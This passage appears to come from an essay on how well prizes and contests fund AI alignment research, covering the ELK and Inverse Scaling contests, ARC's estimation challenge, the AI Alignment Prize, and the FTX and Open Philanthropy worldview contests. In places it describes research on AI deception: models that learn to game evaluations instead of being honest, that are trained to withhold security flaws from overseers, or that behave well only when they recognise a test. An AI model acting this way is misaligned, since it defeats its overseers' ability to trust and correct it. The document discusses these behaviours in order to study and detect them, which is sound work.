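The quality of the entries surprised ARC, and several contained tricks or counterexamples that were new to it. But most explored approaches that ARC's researchers had already considered, and the proposals were more alike than the researchers had expected. A list of known counterexamples probably makes proposals more alike, because it directs everyone to the same gaps.

After the contest, Mark Xu of ARC wrote that nine months of work had mostly ruled out an easy solution based on a "simple trick". He put the chance of a complete solution, one that would work even in the worst case, at perhaps one in three. ARC had hoped to make significant progress within a year towards either a solution or a clear sense of why the problem is hard.

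More than four years later, the problem is still open. ARC has moved towards goals that are easier to define. In *Competing with sampling* (2025), it set out to understand a neural network's outputs better than one can by running it on random inputs. ARC still hopes to detect when an AI system's output looks good for the wrong reasons, which is close to what an ELK solution would do. But according to ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, this goal is "mostly on the back burner", and nobody has managed to state it as a well-defined mathematical conjecture.

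Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) make the problem more precise in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They define honesty mathematically, using diagrams that show what causes what in the AI's environment and which parts its developers can observe. They prove that no feedback-based training method that depends only on the AI's behaviour is certain to produce an honest AI, even if all the feedback is correct. The AI may learn to predict the evaluation instead of being honest.

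The theorem shows that behavioural training isn't guaranteed to succeed, but not that it usually fails. This supports the hint ARC gave entrants in 2022 that it suspected they would have to "open up the black box" and train on the model's internal structure. The theorem doesn't rule out methods that do this.

An experimental contest on ELK may also soon be possible. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Finke, 2026) describes models trained to find security flaws in software but withhold them when the overseer appears not to know the answer. A sponsor could score entrants on how many of the hidden flaws they get such a model to reveal. The results would be easy to check, but a method that works on a model trained to hide things may not work on one that has learned to do so by itself.

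### The Inverse Scaling Prize

The Inverse Scaling Prize of 2022–23 had a winning condition that was easier to measure than the ELK contest's. Language models usually get better at a task as they get larger. The organisers wanted tasks at which larger models do worse, because these might reveal a flaw in how developers train the models.

Entrants submitted a set of questions with correct answers. The organisers tested language models of different sizes from several families on the questions and plotted performance against size. To qualify, an entry had to show performance falling as size increased. Reviewers then judged whether the task was important, new and surprising, and how consistently the trend appeared. The organisers offered a grand prize of $100,000, second prizes of $20,000 and third prizes of $5,000.

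In one winning task, Hindsight Neglect, models had to judge whether a bet had been a good decision. A bet with a 90% chance of losing $100 and a 10% chance of winning $20 loses $88 on average, so taking it is a mistake even if the gambler wins. Each prompt began with several solved examples in which every good bet had won and every bad bet had lost. The model then had to judge a bad bet that had won or a good bet that had lost. Larger models were more likely to go by the result and call a bad bet a good decision because it had won.

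The contest drew just under 100 entries. The organisers gave 11 third prizes, worth $55,000 in all, and withheld the grand prize and all the second prizes because no task met the criteria for either.

Later results soon supported this caution. Jason Wei and colleagues at Google tested the 11 winning tasks on models trained with up to five times as much computing power as any in the contest. Performance still got worse as models got larger on only four tasks. On six it got worse and then improved, and on the last it improved throughout. OpenAI reported in March 2023 that GPT-4 had reversed the trend on Hindsight Neglect.

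This is probably because many of these tasks contain an easy wrong task alongside the right one, such as judging a bet by its result. A small model can do neither task, so it guesses. A medium-sized model learns the easy one, so it does worse than guessing. A larger model can tell which task is intended.

The winners had therefore found something real about the models of 2022, but not a general law about larger models. The same limit applies whenever a sponsor tests entries on current AI systems. A winning entry can show that a behaviour exists, which is enough to refute claims that it never happens, and can give developers something to fix. It can't show that the behaviour will persist, because that would require testing systems that don't exist yet.

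A sponsor who cares about future systems could hold back part of the prize, for example by paying $5,000 when a task meets the condition and another $15,000 if the trend still holds in models released two years later. Entrants would then have a reason to look for lasting flaws, though they would have to trust the sponsor to still be around to pay.

### The missing question

Large prizes need better conditions than small ones, because people will try harder to exploit a loophole worth $1 billion than one worth $5,000. In its 2022 study of a very large alignment prize, Rethink Priorities concluded that the main obstacle was the lack of a "Billion Dollar Question". Money was less of a problem, at least before FTX collapsed. Karnofsky had tentatively expressed interest in spending about $1 billion.

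The study proposed looking for questions that are:

- tractable for people outside the field
- genuinely hard
- interesting to extremely clever people
- worth a huge amount of money to answer

The study also proposed some tests for a draft question. Nearly all alignment researchers should accept it, the people the sponsor hopes to attract should respond positively in a survey, and someone who doubts that alignment prizes are a good idea should have tried to find flaws in it. Entrants should also know what a winning answer would look like. Xu had told the study's author that a condition amounting to "these five alignment researchers think your proposal will work" would not be clear enough. The study therefore favored engineering problems, where a solution either works or doesn't, and advised against an enormous prize for theory.

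The FTX Future Fund once mentioned a few candidate winning conditions, including reverse-engineering 100% of a neural network the size of GoogLeNet, an image-recognition system from 2014. Even with the 100% target, a judge would have to decide when an explanation was good enough, because researchers don't agree on what it means to understand a network completely.

Another was to make image-recognition systems almost impossible to fool with slightly altered pictures, without making them worse at recognising ordinary ones. A sponsor could test this by paying people to attack the winning system, but attackers who fail at first might succeed after the sponsor has awarded the prize. It's also unclear how much a solution would do to prevent an existential catastrophe, because a system that recognises images reliably can still pursue the wrong goal.

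These examples show how hard it is to meet both requirements. The criteria also conflict. Alignment researchers disagree about which problems matter most, so a question that nearly all of them accept may be one that few consider central. If outsiders can take up a question quickly, insiders have probably already separated it from the hardest parts of the problem.

A prize also needs people to compare research programmes and argue openly about which are most valuable. According to the study, Karnofsky thought that between zero and five people were doing this work. The people best qualified to write the question were also the busiest. One suggestion in the study was to replace the single question with several $10 million contests, for mathematicians, philosophers, machine-learning researchers and so on. That would reduce the damage from one badly chosen question, but the sponsor would need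 several good questions.

### ARC's scored contest

The closest thing to progress on this problem may be a much smaller contest that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) opened in 2026. In *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, ARC says its research has developed enough that people can make progress on some of its core problems by improving a well-defined score. It says its earlier prizes were either more educational or less central to its work.

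The challenge concerns neural networks whose internal numbers, or weights, are random. Entrants write a program that reads the weights and estimates the network's average output over random inputs. The easy method is to run the network many times and average the outputs, but each run uses part of a fixed computing budget. ARC hopes entrants will find ways to calculate the answer more directly from the weights. A computer scores each program by its average squared error.

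ARC's long-term aim is to estimate how often an AI system would do something catastrophic. Testing may not reveal this, because a very intelligent system might recognise the test and behave well. An estimate based on its weights wouldn't depend on seeing it misbehave. But a network with random weights has learned nothing, so it has no goals to hide. ARC is betting that methods for random networks will extend to trained ones, and that the results will eventually apply to dangerous behaviour. The contest easily meets the first requirement, but whether it meets the second depends on that bet.

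The score also had to be protected from cheating. ARC warned entrants that they could cheat its tool for counting computation, for instance by changing the counts held in memory. In *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026), AIcrowd, the company that runs the contest, set stricter limits on what programs may do and warned that code allowed in phase 1 could now lead to disqualification. It also cut the daily limit on submissions from 50 per team to 10. The second phase closes on 17 October 2026.

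A sponsor can also receive a good score without learning how it was achieved, which is what the sponsor most wants to know. *A technique census of Phase 1*, a survey on the contest's forum, cites an entrant who looked through 1,405 scored submissions. Of these, 864 beat the entrant's own, and nearly all of those came without an explanation. The survey remarks that "score prizes reward silence". A team with a good method gains nothing by describing it to rivals while the contest is still running.

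ARC tried to correct this with separate prizes, of $10,000 in phase 1 and $20,000 in phase 2, for the method that most improves its understanding. It awards these at its own discretion, so they depend on the human judgment that the score was supposed to replace. The unrelated ARC Prize, for progress on a set of reasoning puzzles, had a stricter solution in 2024, which was to require winners to publish their code. MindsAI had the highest score, 55.5%, but hadn't published its code, so first prize went to a team with 53.5%.

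### Entries written by AI

Until recently, the work of writing an entry limited how many entries a sponsor had to read. With a language model, someone can now produce a plausible report in a few minutes, while an expert may still need hours to find out that it's wrong.

Bug bounties were the first prizes to be flooded with AI-generated entries. The maintainers of curl, a data-transfer program that runs on billions of devices, offered bounties for security flaws from 2019 until January 2026 and paid more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed flaws. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, wrote that more than 15% of reports had once turned out to be real, but fewer than 5% did in 2025. The maintainers therefore went from reading fewer than seven reports for each real flaw to reading more than 20. Stenberg blamed AI-generated reports and hoped people would stop sending them if there was no reward.

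Other projects kept accepting reports but restricted who could send them. Node.js, a widely used system for running JavaScript programs, began requiring a minimum reputation score on the website that handles its reports. A rule like this undermines one of the main reasons for holding an open contest, because it also excludes brilliant newcomers who have no reputation yet. A small deposit, returned to anyone who makes an honest attempt, might discourage careless entries without excluding unknown people, although it would deter some who are short of money.

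The problem is unchecked work, not AI itself. In 2025, a researcher ran AI-based tools on curl's code and sent Stenberg a long list of possible faults, which led the maintainers to make about 50 corrections. A ban on AI would have prevented those corrections and been hard to enforce.

The Alignment Research Center's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* (2026) encourages entrants to use language models but requires them to disclose how much of the code and explanation a model wrote. Entrants who aren't sure why their program works must say so, and they must label any explanation they haven't checked as guesswork. Judges who notice a dubious claim stated confidently may skip the rest of the entry.

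The order of judging matters at least as much as these rules. ARC expects to start with the explanations attached to the highest-scoring programs, so a computer can reject many weak entries before anyone reads them. The ELK contest had no such filter. A sponsor who repeated it today might receive thousands of fluent proposals, and an expert would have to understand each one before looking for a counterexample.

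### Proofs that a computer can check

AI has also made some prizes easier to judge, because it can now do much of the work of writing mathematical proofs in languages such as Lean, which let a computer check every step. This work used to be so laborious that few entrants would have done it. If the computer accepts a proof, the theorem follows from the definitions, whether a professor, a student or a language model wrote it. The sponsor can also handle many bad proofs, because rejecting them takes little computing time.

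Automatic checking can handle more entries than a panel could judge. ARC Prize (2025) received 15,154 entries from 1,455 teams in its second year, and didn't pay its grand prize because no entry met the condition. If each entry had taken 1.4 hours to judge by hand, as was guessed for the Cause Exploration Prizes, the judging would have taken over 21,000 hours, or more than ten years of full-time work.

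A computer can check a proof only against the statement it is given. In late 2025, an AI system called Aristotle produced a Lean proof for a problem on a list of open questions by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The proof was correct, but mathematicians soon pointed out that the problem as worded on the list was easier than another version, which remained unsolved. If a sponsor had offered a prize for solving the problem as listed, it would have had to pay for the easier result.

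Some alignment questions would suit this kind of prize. Maximilian Snyder's impossibility proof for the AI Alignment Awards, for example, is a short piece of mathematics that Lean could check. A sponsor could also offer a prize for a theorem about honesty, using Friedl and colleagues' definitions. They assume that an AI system finds the best possible strategy however its environment changes. No real system does this, so the sponsor would first have to decide whether a result about an ideal system is worth paying for.

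That decision still takes expert judgement, but the sponsor can make it once, before the contest opens. It can publish the formal statement, invite people to look for loopholes, and pay a small bounty for each one they find. The amount of work doesn't grow with the number of entries, whereas a panel that reads prose has to make a new judgement for each entry.

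## Whether a prize pays for work that would have been done anyway

A prize with a clear winning condition and good judges can still achieve little, because the winners might have done the same work without it. **Additionality** is the share of rewarded work that people would not have done without the prize. Suppose a sponsor pays $10,000 for each of ten papers, and only two of them exist because of the prize. Additionality is 20%, and the sponsor has spent $100,000 to get two extra papers, or $50,000 each.

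Additionality is hard to measure, because nobody can observe what the winners would have done without the prize. It is also often a matter of degree, since a prize might get a researcher to finish a paper a year early or to publish notes they would otherwise have kept private. The definition covers only rewarded work, so a contest could have no additionality and still lead thirty losing entrants to try the problem.

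Contests for the best work are especially likely to pay for work that would have been done anyway. People who would have done the work without a prize have often been working on the subject longest, so they tend to beat the entrants who try it only because of the prize, who are often beginners.

### The AI Alignment Prize

When the AI Alignment Prize ended, winners, losers and people who did not enter all publicly discussed whether it had paid for work that would have been done anyway. Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2017) launched the prize in *Announcing the AI Alignment Prize*, offering $5,000 of Paul Christiano's money for work that advanced understanding of AI alignment. No organisation backed the prize. Entries could be any length but had to contain novel ideas, be the entrant's own work, and be first published online between 3 November and 31 December 2017.

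These rules restricted when people published but not when they did the research, so someone who had spent all of 2017 on a paper could put it online in December and enter it.

Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano wrote in *Announcement* that the first round drew far more entries than they had dared to hope for, and that they paid six winners a total of $15,000 instead of $5,000. Entrants didn't know about the extra $10,000 in advance, so it can't have attracted any of those entries and could only encourage people to enter later rounds. But while the second round was open, the organisers admitted that they hadn't made it clear enough that the contest was continuing with more prize money.

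Entries fell from more than 40 to 10 by the last round. By LessWrong's count, the four rounds produced 17 awards totaling $60,000, an average of about $3,500. If only two of the 17 winning entries existed because of the prize, each of those two cost $30,000.

In the last round, Alexander Turner won $7,500 for a way to penalise an AI system for having too large an impact on its surroundings. Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), shared another $7,500 for a series of posts about agents that are part of the world they reason about. Ryan Carey and Wei Dai won $2,500 each.

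The organisers then stopped. They said that the prize had stimulated a lot of good work, but that participation was falling and they didn't think it was worth continuing in the same form. Slepnev, who had suggested ending it, gave more detail when readers asked:

- The prize was small in both money and prestige. He didn't believe anyone would do good work on AI safety just for a chance at $5,000.
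- As entries fell, so did the prestige of winning, which would reduce entries further.
- Ten times as much money might have helped, but he expected it to attract mostly bad entries.
- It was "not fun to work on a project without growth", and he had no good ideas for making it grow.

He still thought the prize was a good way to spend money, and said its main drawback was the time it took the organisers. Fewer entries would have taken less time to read, so the decision seems to have depended as much on morale as on value for money.

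Mowshowitz promised to write up the lessons within a month and invited people to pester him if he didn't. They did, but one reader later looked through his posts and found no such write-up. It seems never to have appeared, which is a pity, because the organisers knew more than anyone about who had entered and why.

### What winners and non-entrants said

The clearest example of a prize prompting additional work is an essay on a learning-theoretic research agenda, a plan for approaching alignment through the mathematics of how machines learn. Its author usually avoided publishing anything without a substantial theorem, but thought this essay would suit the prize. The author said that without the prize, the essay would probably not have existed, or would at least have come out much later. The author already had the ideas, but the prize prompted them to write these down for other people, which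 they thought in hindsight had been worth the time.

One commenter noticed that every winner seemed either to work on alignment full-time or to have the financial support to concentrate on it. Turner replied that he had developed his winning idea of summer 2018 in his spare time, while doing coursework and research on designing molecules. So the prize did reach somebody outside the profession. But Turner had developed the idea for an application to the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research group at Berkeley, and thought about it on his daily walks and when he was bored in class. He would probably have done most of this work without the prize.

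When Turner won again in the last round, CHAI (2019) announced it on its website and described him as a former intern. The prize may have helped his career by then, but he had already entered the field.

Several people said the prize had not changed what they did. One had considered writing more to compete for the money, but didn't. Another lost interest after seeing that most of the winners were established people who would have done their work anyway. This reader thought the prize should pay for research that wouldn't otherwise happen, but that after the first round it had simply rewarded the best recent work. A third thought about 30 people who would not otherwise have tried alignment research had entered early on, then given up because the winning entries looked more polished than anything they thought they could produce.

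The figure of 30 is the difference between the number of entries in the first and last rounds, so it's a rough guess. If it's right, the prize cost $2,000 for each newcomer who tried the subject, and most of them stopped working on it.

All this testimony comes from a handful of people who chose to comment on a forum post. The contest received about 99 entries, and most entrants didn't explain their motives. Winners may feel they should credit the prize, and people who didn't enter may want to give a better reason than not getting round to it. The comments show that the prize produced or hastened at least one essay and that some people found the list of winners discouraging. They can't be used to estimate what share of the winning work wouldn't have been done without the prize.

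Turner suggested surveying the entrants, because his own experience might not be typical. After paying the winners, the organisers could have asked every entrant when they began the work and what they would have done without the contest. Entrants would have had less reason to flatter the sponsor, since their answers could no longer affect the awards.

### Whether to exclude work already under way

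The argument began after the second round, when one reader objected to an award for a 67-page paper that was already in progress and happened to come out while the contest was open. The reader couldn't see the point of paying for it if the prize was meant to prompt work that otherwise wouldn't happen.

Christiano replied that he wanted a world in which good alignment work always gets funding and the people who do it have plenty of money. Excluding work that was already under way would only leave money with him that could have gone to someone doing alignment research. He also thought such a rule would create bad incentives, because every winner would have to make it look plausible that the prize had made a difference, and it would become very hard to tell when it really had. He already wished there were less social pressure of that kind.

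Paying only for work that would not have been done anyway can create bad incentives. Suppose two researchers write equally good papers. One says she would have written hers anyway, and the other says he wrote his for the prize. A sponsor who pays only for additional work rewards him and not her, even if he is lying. Next time, she will have a reason to lie too. She may also do better to put off a promising project until somebody announces a prize for it.

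Another reader thought a sponsor should reward output and simply observe how much of it would not have been done without the prize. Another said that if the aim was to make alignment research more prestigious, it didn't matter whether the prize had motivated the winners, as long as people trusted the judges to choose the most useful work. The original critic agreed that the boundary was usually fuzzy but thought this paper was clearly on the wrong side of it. When an organiser asked how to phrase a rule, nobody offered one.

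Christiano's argument about money is weaker as a defence of prizes. A sponsor who wants good researchers to have enough to live on can give them money directly, and should start with those who have least. A prize may change nothing for someone with a full salary, whereas $7,500 could let a student give up a teaching job for a term to do research. Turner was in roughly that position, because he had no research funding during the academic year and worked as a teaching assistant. In such a case, the prize might pay for additional work later, even if it had no effect on the work it rewarded.

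One commenter on the final results suggested a rule that would favour people like this. The contest would be split into a conventional prize, meant to be prestigious, and a second prize that ran continuously and paid for any work above a certain standard, minus any salary, grants or other prizes the winner had already received for it. Judges could apply this rule without asking about motives. But funding is only a rough guide to whether someone would have done the work anyway, because some people will work unpaid without a prize, as Turner did. The deduction would also give entrants a reason to hide their other funding or turn it down.

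### How long a prize must run

Another commenter accepted that paying established researchers for work they would have done anyway is, in itself, "burning cash", but thought it could still be the right way to start. In the commenter's view, a few people produce most of the important research, so they will win the early rounds of any contest. Others will then see that good work reliably earns money, and some will spend months or years learning to do it. The commenter thought this process could easily take more than a year. A sponsor who expected important new work within six months would have to believe that alignment is fairly easy and that many people can already contribute.

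The two sides agree about much of what happened in the first few rounds. They disagree mainly about how long people take to change their plans in response to a prize. A contest that keeps paying the same established researchers has failed if people respond within months, but it may not have had time to work if they need several years.

People are also more likely to change their plans if they expect the prize to last. Suppose a programmer would have to give up $30,000 in earnings to study alignment for a year, and could then make an average of $15,000 a year more than in their present job by competing for an annual prize. If the chance that the prize survives from one year to the next is s, the programmer can expect s/(1 − s) further rounds after the year of study:

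| Chance of surviving each year | Expected further rounds | Expected gain | Gain minus cost of study |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | $15,000 | −$15,000 |
| 67% | 2 | $30,000 | $0 |
| 90% | 9 | $135,000 | $105,000 |

If the contest has a 50% chance of survival, the sponsor would have to double the programmer's annual gain for the year of study to break even. The year would also break even if the chance of survival rose to 67%. A sponsor might raise it that far by setting aside several years' prize money at the start, though this ties up the money and commits the sponsor to a contest that may turn out badly.

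In 2017, Mowshowitz and Slepnev promised further rounds of the AI Alignment Prize only if the first was successful, and they announced each later round separately. The contest accepted entries for about 14 months in total. Nobody could sensibly have changed careers because of it, so its results don't show whether a steadier prize would have worked.

One reader had missed the last deadline and was looking forward to the next round. A doctoral student had expected to have more to write up later and thought the recognition and money would have helped get it published. Another commenter thought that the 10 or 12 entries in each of the last two rounds might have been normal for a prize of this size, and that the larger number of entries at the start had raised the organisers' expectations too high.

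The other evidence for patience is indirect. It comes from the Royal Agricultural Society's fixed three-year cycle of prizes and from the growth of scientific topics after recognition prizes. Neither shows how long alignment researchers would take to respond.

### The Corrigibility Research Fund

The Corrigibility Research Fund is trying to create this kind of expectation through retroactive prizes. Peter McCluskey, a long-standing donor to alignment research, provided the money, and Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, manages the fund as an unpaid volunteer. Lightcone Infrastructure, the non-profit that houses it, has the final say on payments.

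*Announcing the Corrigibility Research Fund* (2026) promised more than $100,000 in prizes for research done that year, and about the same amount in grants. Harms gave several reasons for using prizes. They reward work whose quality he can already see, honour good researchers in public, and spare people the trouble of applying. Only his final reason depends on prizes prompting work that would not have been done anyway. He thinks they sometimes buy more research per dollar than grants, because many people will consider whether they have an idea that could win.

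Anyone can send Harms a suggestion, but researchers don't need to apply for a prize, so they don't have to claim that the money changed what they did. This avoids the problem Christiano described. The same work can win more than once, possibly in different years, so a researcher could earn more as its value became clearer.

In July 2026, Harms gave six researchers a total of $27,000, mostly to learn how to run the process. The fund originally planned to add $40,000 at the end of September and at least $60,000 in mid-December, which would bring the year's total to at least $127,000. That is more than twice what the AI Alignment Prize paid in four rounds, but only enough to support one or two full-time researchers. One commenter on the AI Alignment Prize had suggested that prizes might start to work once a productive person could expect to live on them, and this fund is far too small for that.

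Harms says that he intends to keep rewarding earlier work if the fund continues into 2027, but that he can't guarantee its long-term finances. So a researcher deciding today whether to spend two years on corrigibility can't count on a prize at the end.

To avoid conflicts of interest, Harms won't give prizes to himself, his family or anyone currently at MIRI. This rule may also direct slightly more of the money to work that wouldn't have been done otherwise, because MIRI already pays its researchers to work on alignment. But it could also exclude the best work of the year.

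Relying on one judge makes the fund quick to run, but researchers have to predict that person's taste. Harms has tried to limit this problem by welcoming work that disagrees with him, and he set aside prize money for a critic of corrigibility. In *Corrigibility Research Fund Grantees Round 1*, he also says he was embarrassed to have overlooked an impressive paper on corrigibility by Rubi Hudson when it came out the year before. Researchers therefore can't be sure that even a specialist who follows the subject closely will notice good work.

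Harms's grant decisions give some idea of how much a second opinion might matter. In *How I'm Evaluating Corrigibility Grant Applications*, he describes reading the applications himself and then having the language model Claude assess 93 of them, using a draft of his criteria. In about 13% of cases, he changed his mind about whether an application was promising after reading Claude's view. Another human expert might have disagreed with him more often, since Claude was following his criteria and could sometimes see how he had replied to the applicant.

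Grants can also pay for work that would have been done anyway. Harms awarded eight, totaling $132,000, many of them to people who weren't established in AI safety. His ideal applicant is a relative outsider who was interested in corrigibility before the fund existed. That earlier interest helps him tell sincere applicants from people who only want the money, but it also makes it more likely that they would have worked on the subject without a grant. The largest grant, $35,000, went to Ian Kahn, who was already studying corrigibility for his graduate thesis. If the money lets him work on it full-time, it adds hours to a project he would have pursued anyway.

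### Impact certificates

A retroactive prize comes too late for a researcher who needs money to do the work. An impact certificate could solve this. The researcher sells an investor the right to any future prize for a piece of work, and lives on the money while doing it. If the work wins, the investor collects the prize. Harms says he would especially like to encourage such partnerships.

Suppose a researcher needs $20,000 for a project that has a one-in-four chance of winning a $100,000 prize. The right to the prize is worth $25,000 on average, so an investor can buy it for $20,000 and expect a profit of $5,000, and the researcher doesn't have to risk any savings. But if there is only a 50% chance that the prize fund will still exist when the work is finished, that right is worth $12,500 and the investor won't pay enough to fund the project.

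Impact Markets could not find more funders. Its experience shows that certificates need a reliable final buyer, but not whether having one would lead to more research.

Certificates can also pay for work that would have been done anyway. An investor makes the same profit either way, and the safest certificate to buy is for a paper that is nearly finished. To fund new work, investors would have to back projects early, when the work is hardest to judge. They would then face much the same choice as a grant-maker, but with their own money at risk.

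## Contests held to test a funder's own beliefs

A funder can offer a prize to whoever shows that the beliefs behind its spending are wrong. Suppose a foundation spends $100 million a year on AI alignment because it puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 15%. If a good argument lowered that estimate to 1%, much of the money might do more good elsewhere, and if one raised it to 50%, the foundation should probably spend faster.

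A prize suits this aim because the foundation can't easily hire its best critic. It doesn't know which argument it has missed or who has thought of it, and people who find the subject silly rarely apply for grants from those who take it seriously. But the judges hold the belief being tested and have acted on it for years, so they have reasons to find objections weak. They also may not understand objections from fields they don't know.

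### The Future Fund's prize

The FTX Future Fund launched its AI Worldview Prize in September 2022 to test its own beliefs about AI. Nick Beckstead wrote in the announcement that the fund's views about AI affected how it would allocate hundreds of millions of dollars, and that outsiders hadn't scrutinised those views enough. The fund also wanted a "bold and decisive" test of prizes as a way of giving money away.

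Beckstead published his own probabilities for three claims and how much those probabilities would have to change to earn someone a large prize. Two concern when someone will develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defined roughly as AI that can do any human job for $25 an hour or less. The third is that, if AGI arrives by 2070, people will lose control of it and humanity will go extinct or lose most of its potential.

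| Claim | Beckstead's estimate | Change that earned $500,000 | Change that earned $1.5 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from loss of control, given AGI by 2070 | 15% | down to 7% or up to 35% | below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI by 2043 | 20% | down to 10% or up to 45% | below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI by 2100 | 60% | down to 30% | none offered |

Even if nobody changed the fund's mind, it promised at least three prizes of $50,000 and three of $15,000, a total of $195,000.

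An entrant who thought the fund was too relaxed needed stronger evidence to win the same $1.5 million than one who thought it was too worried. Odds are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it isn't, so a probability of 15% means odds of 0.18. By Bayes' rule, new evidence multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. To move the fund from 15% to above 75%, an entrant needed evidence with a ratio of 17. To move it below 3%, the evidence had to divide the odds by only 5.7.

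One commenter objected to having thresholds at all. If two essays each moved the fund halfway to a threshold, it might pay only the second author, or neither. Thresholds also gave an entrant with good arguments on both sides a reason to leave out those on one side. The commenter suggested paying in proportion to the change instead. Another replied that this would overpay for small changes, because moving a tenth of the way to a threshold affects about a tenth as many decisions and improves each by about a tenth as much, so it is worth only 1% of the full change. The fund did reserve the right to split a prize between entries that reached a threshold together.

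Several potential entrants said they couldn't tell what would change Beckstead's mind. One pointed out that experts had already criticised reports the fund relied on, apparently without much effect. The economist Dietrich Vollrath, for example, had put the chance of explosive economic growth at "Like 0% low". Other commenters thought the entrant had exaggerated how negative the reviews were.

The fund also didn't promise to read every entry. It planned to rely partly on people it trusted to flag the good ones, and it expected a winning essay to attract a lot of positive attention first. That is a poor way to find outside criticism, because the people voting on the forums mostly shared the fund's views. A commenter said that about half the winners of the Cause Exploration Prizes had attracted almost no attention on the forum, and that the judges found them only because they had committed to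 reading every entry.

Beckstead accepted that entrants might doubt whether people who had spent tens of millions of dollars on AI would admit a mistake. His remedy was a second panel of superforecasters, people with outstanding records of predicting events, chosen by the company Good Judgment. If they thought the fund had wrongly refused an entrant one of the largest prizes, the fund would pay that entrant at least $200,000. The superforecasters never got to use this power, but it seems a sensible check, since the fund could still judge what changed its own mind but would have had to pay when impartial readers disagreed.

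### When the sponsor can't pay

The contest had been open for about seven weeks when FTX collapsed. The fund's team resigned on 10 November 2022, writing that it probably could not honour many of its grants (Reynolds, 2022, *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried’s charity FTX Future Fund have quit*). FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. Beckstead added a note to the announcement saying the prizes now seemed very unlikely to be paid, so the fund's test of prizes ended without a result.

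One entrant in FTX's contest had already spent a couple of weeks on research and was planning to spend another five. Grant recipients were hurt too. Some university researchers never received money they had been promised, and others were trying to return grants before anyone ordered them to (ABI 2023, summarising a Reuters report). But a researcher who loses a grant before starting can use the time for something else, whereas a prize entrant has already done the work. FTX's entrants had also agreed that the decisions were entirely at the fund's discretion and that it wasn't liable for any damages, so they probably had little to claim in court.

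An entrant's expected winnings are the prize multiplied by the chance of winning and the chance that the sponsor pays. A 2% chance of $500,000 is worth $10,000, but only $8,000 if there is a 20% chance that the sponsor won't pay. In the basic contest model, total spending by entrants also falls by a fifth, so a distrusted sponsor gets less work for the same advertised prize.

The safest remedy is for the sponsor to give the prize money to an independent party before the contest opens, with instructions to pay whomever the judges choose. The sponsor's creditors must have no claim on it. Even this might not have fully protected FTX's prizewinners, because prosecutors accused the company's founder of stealing customers' money, and people who receive stolen money may have to give it back. A second funder could also guarantee the prize, which works as long as the two funders don't depend on the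 same fortune.

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, announced that it would hold its own contest so that the effort of the Future Fund's entrants wouldn't go to waste (Open Philanthropy, 2022). It didn't take over FTX's promises, and it warned that the prizes would be smaller and the judges different. It accepted anything published since 23 September 2022, the day the Future Fund's contest had opened.

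Published rules give entrants weaker protection. Open Philanthropy's *AI Worldviews Contest Official Rules* allowed the funder to end the contest at any time, for reasons including financial difficulties. If it did so before choosing winners, it would "make alternate arrangements to award the prizes". But entrants had to accept that entering created no contract and that the foundation supplying the money had no obligation to them, so they were relying mainly on the funder's wealth and reputation. Another rule disqualified entries that damaged the sponsor's reputation. This may be standard legal wording, but it is odd in a contest that asks for criticism.

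Entrants could also pass some of the risk to investors by using Manifund, a website for funding charitable projects, to sell impact certificates for their essays. An author who sold the rights to half of any winnings would keep the investors' money even if the sponsor went bankrupt.

### Open Philanthropy's contest

Open Philanthropy (2023) asked how likely AGI was by 2043, and how likely an existential catastrophe from loss of control was if AGI arrived by 2070. The funder kept the judges anonymous so that nobody would write for one person's tastes, but published their estimates, which ranged from about 10% to 45% on the first question and 5% to 50% on the second. The panel included staff who worked on global health and staff who worked on long-term risks. Because the judges' estimates on the second question varied tenfold, at least some of them could accept an objection without abandoning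 their own position.

The contest set no thresholds. Judges gave each essay up to ten points for uncovering considerations that changed their beliefs, weighted at 67%, and up to ten for clarifying the concepts involved, weighted at 33%. An essay that changed no judge's beliefs could still score 3.3 out of 10, about as much as one that scored five for changing beliefs and zero for clarity.

The contest drew 135 entries and paid $225,000 to six winners, as reported by Schukraft (2023), in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*. The two first prizes went to an essay on interest rates and one on human evolution. The other winners argued that:

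- AI systems are unlikely to fake good behaviour during training (David Wheaton, $37,500)
- comparable past events can provide a starting estimate of the risk of an AI takeover (Zach Freitas-Groff, $37,500)
- training AI systems to imitate people is probably safe (Michael Cohen, $25,000)
- forecasts of AI risk look different once they account for uncertainty about each step (Alex Bates, $25,000).

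Five of the six dealt mainly with risk. An entrant who had written about when AGI would arrive said it would have been nice to know beforehand that the judges were more interested in risk.

Open Philanthropy separately gave $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022. Superforecasters and specialists estimated existential risks and tried to change one another's minds. The superforecasters remained much less worried about AI than the specialists. Schukraft called the results the best recent challenge to Open Philanthropy's views on AI.

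This was a recognition prize, and it went to an organisation that Open Philanthropy already knew and had recommended for $6.3 million in grants. Open Philanthropy had invited everyone to challenge its views, but it thought the best recent challenge came from outside the contest.

### Interest rates as evidence about AI

*AGI and the EMH*, the prizewinning essay by Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, starts from the idea that people save less if they expect to be either very rich or dead. Lenders then have less money to offer, so interest rates rise. The standard formula is

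r = ρ + σg

where r is the real interest rate (the rate after inflation), ρ is how much people discount the future, including the chance that they won't live to see it, g is expected economic growth, and σ is how strongly they prefer steady spending over time. With ρ at 1% and σ at 1, growth of 2% gives a rate of 3%, and growth of 30% gives 31%. But the American 30-year real rate was 1.6% at the end of 2022. Either investors were badly wrong, in which case anyone who saw this could profit, or AI was unlikely to transform the economy or kill everyone within 30 years.

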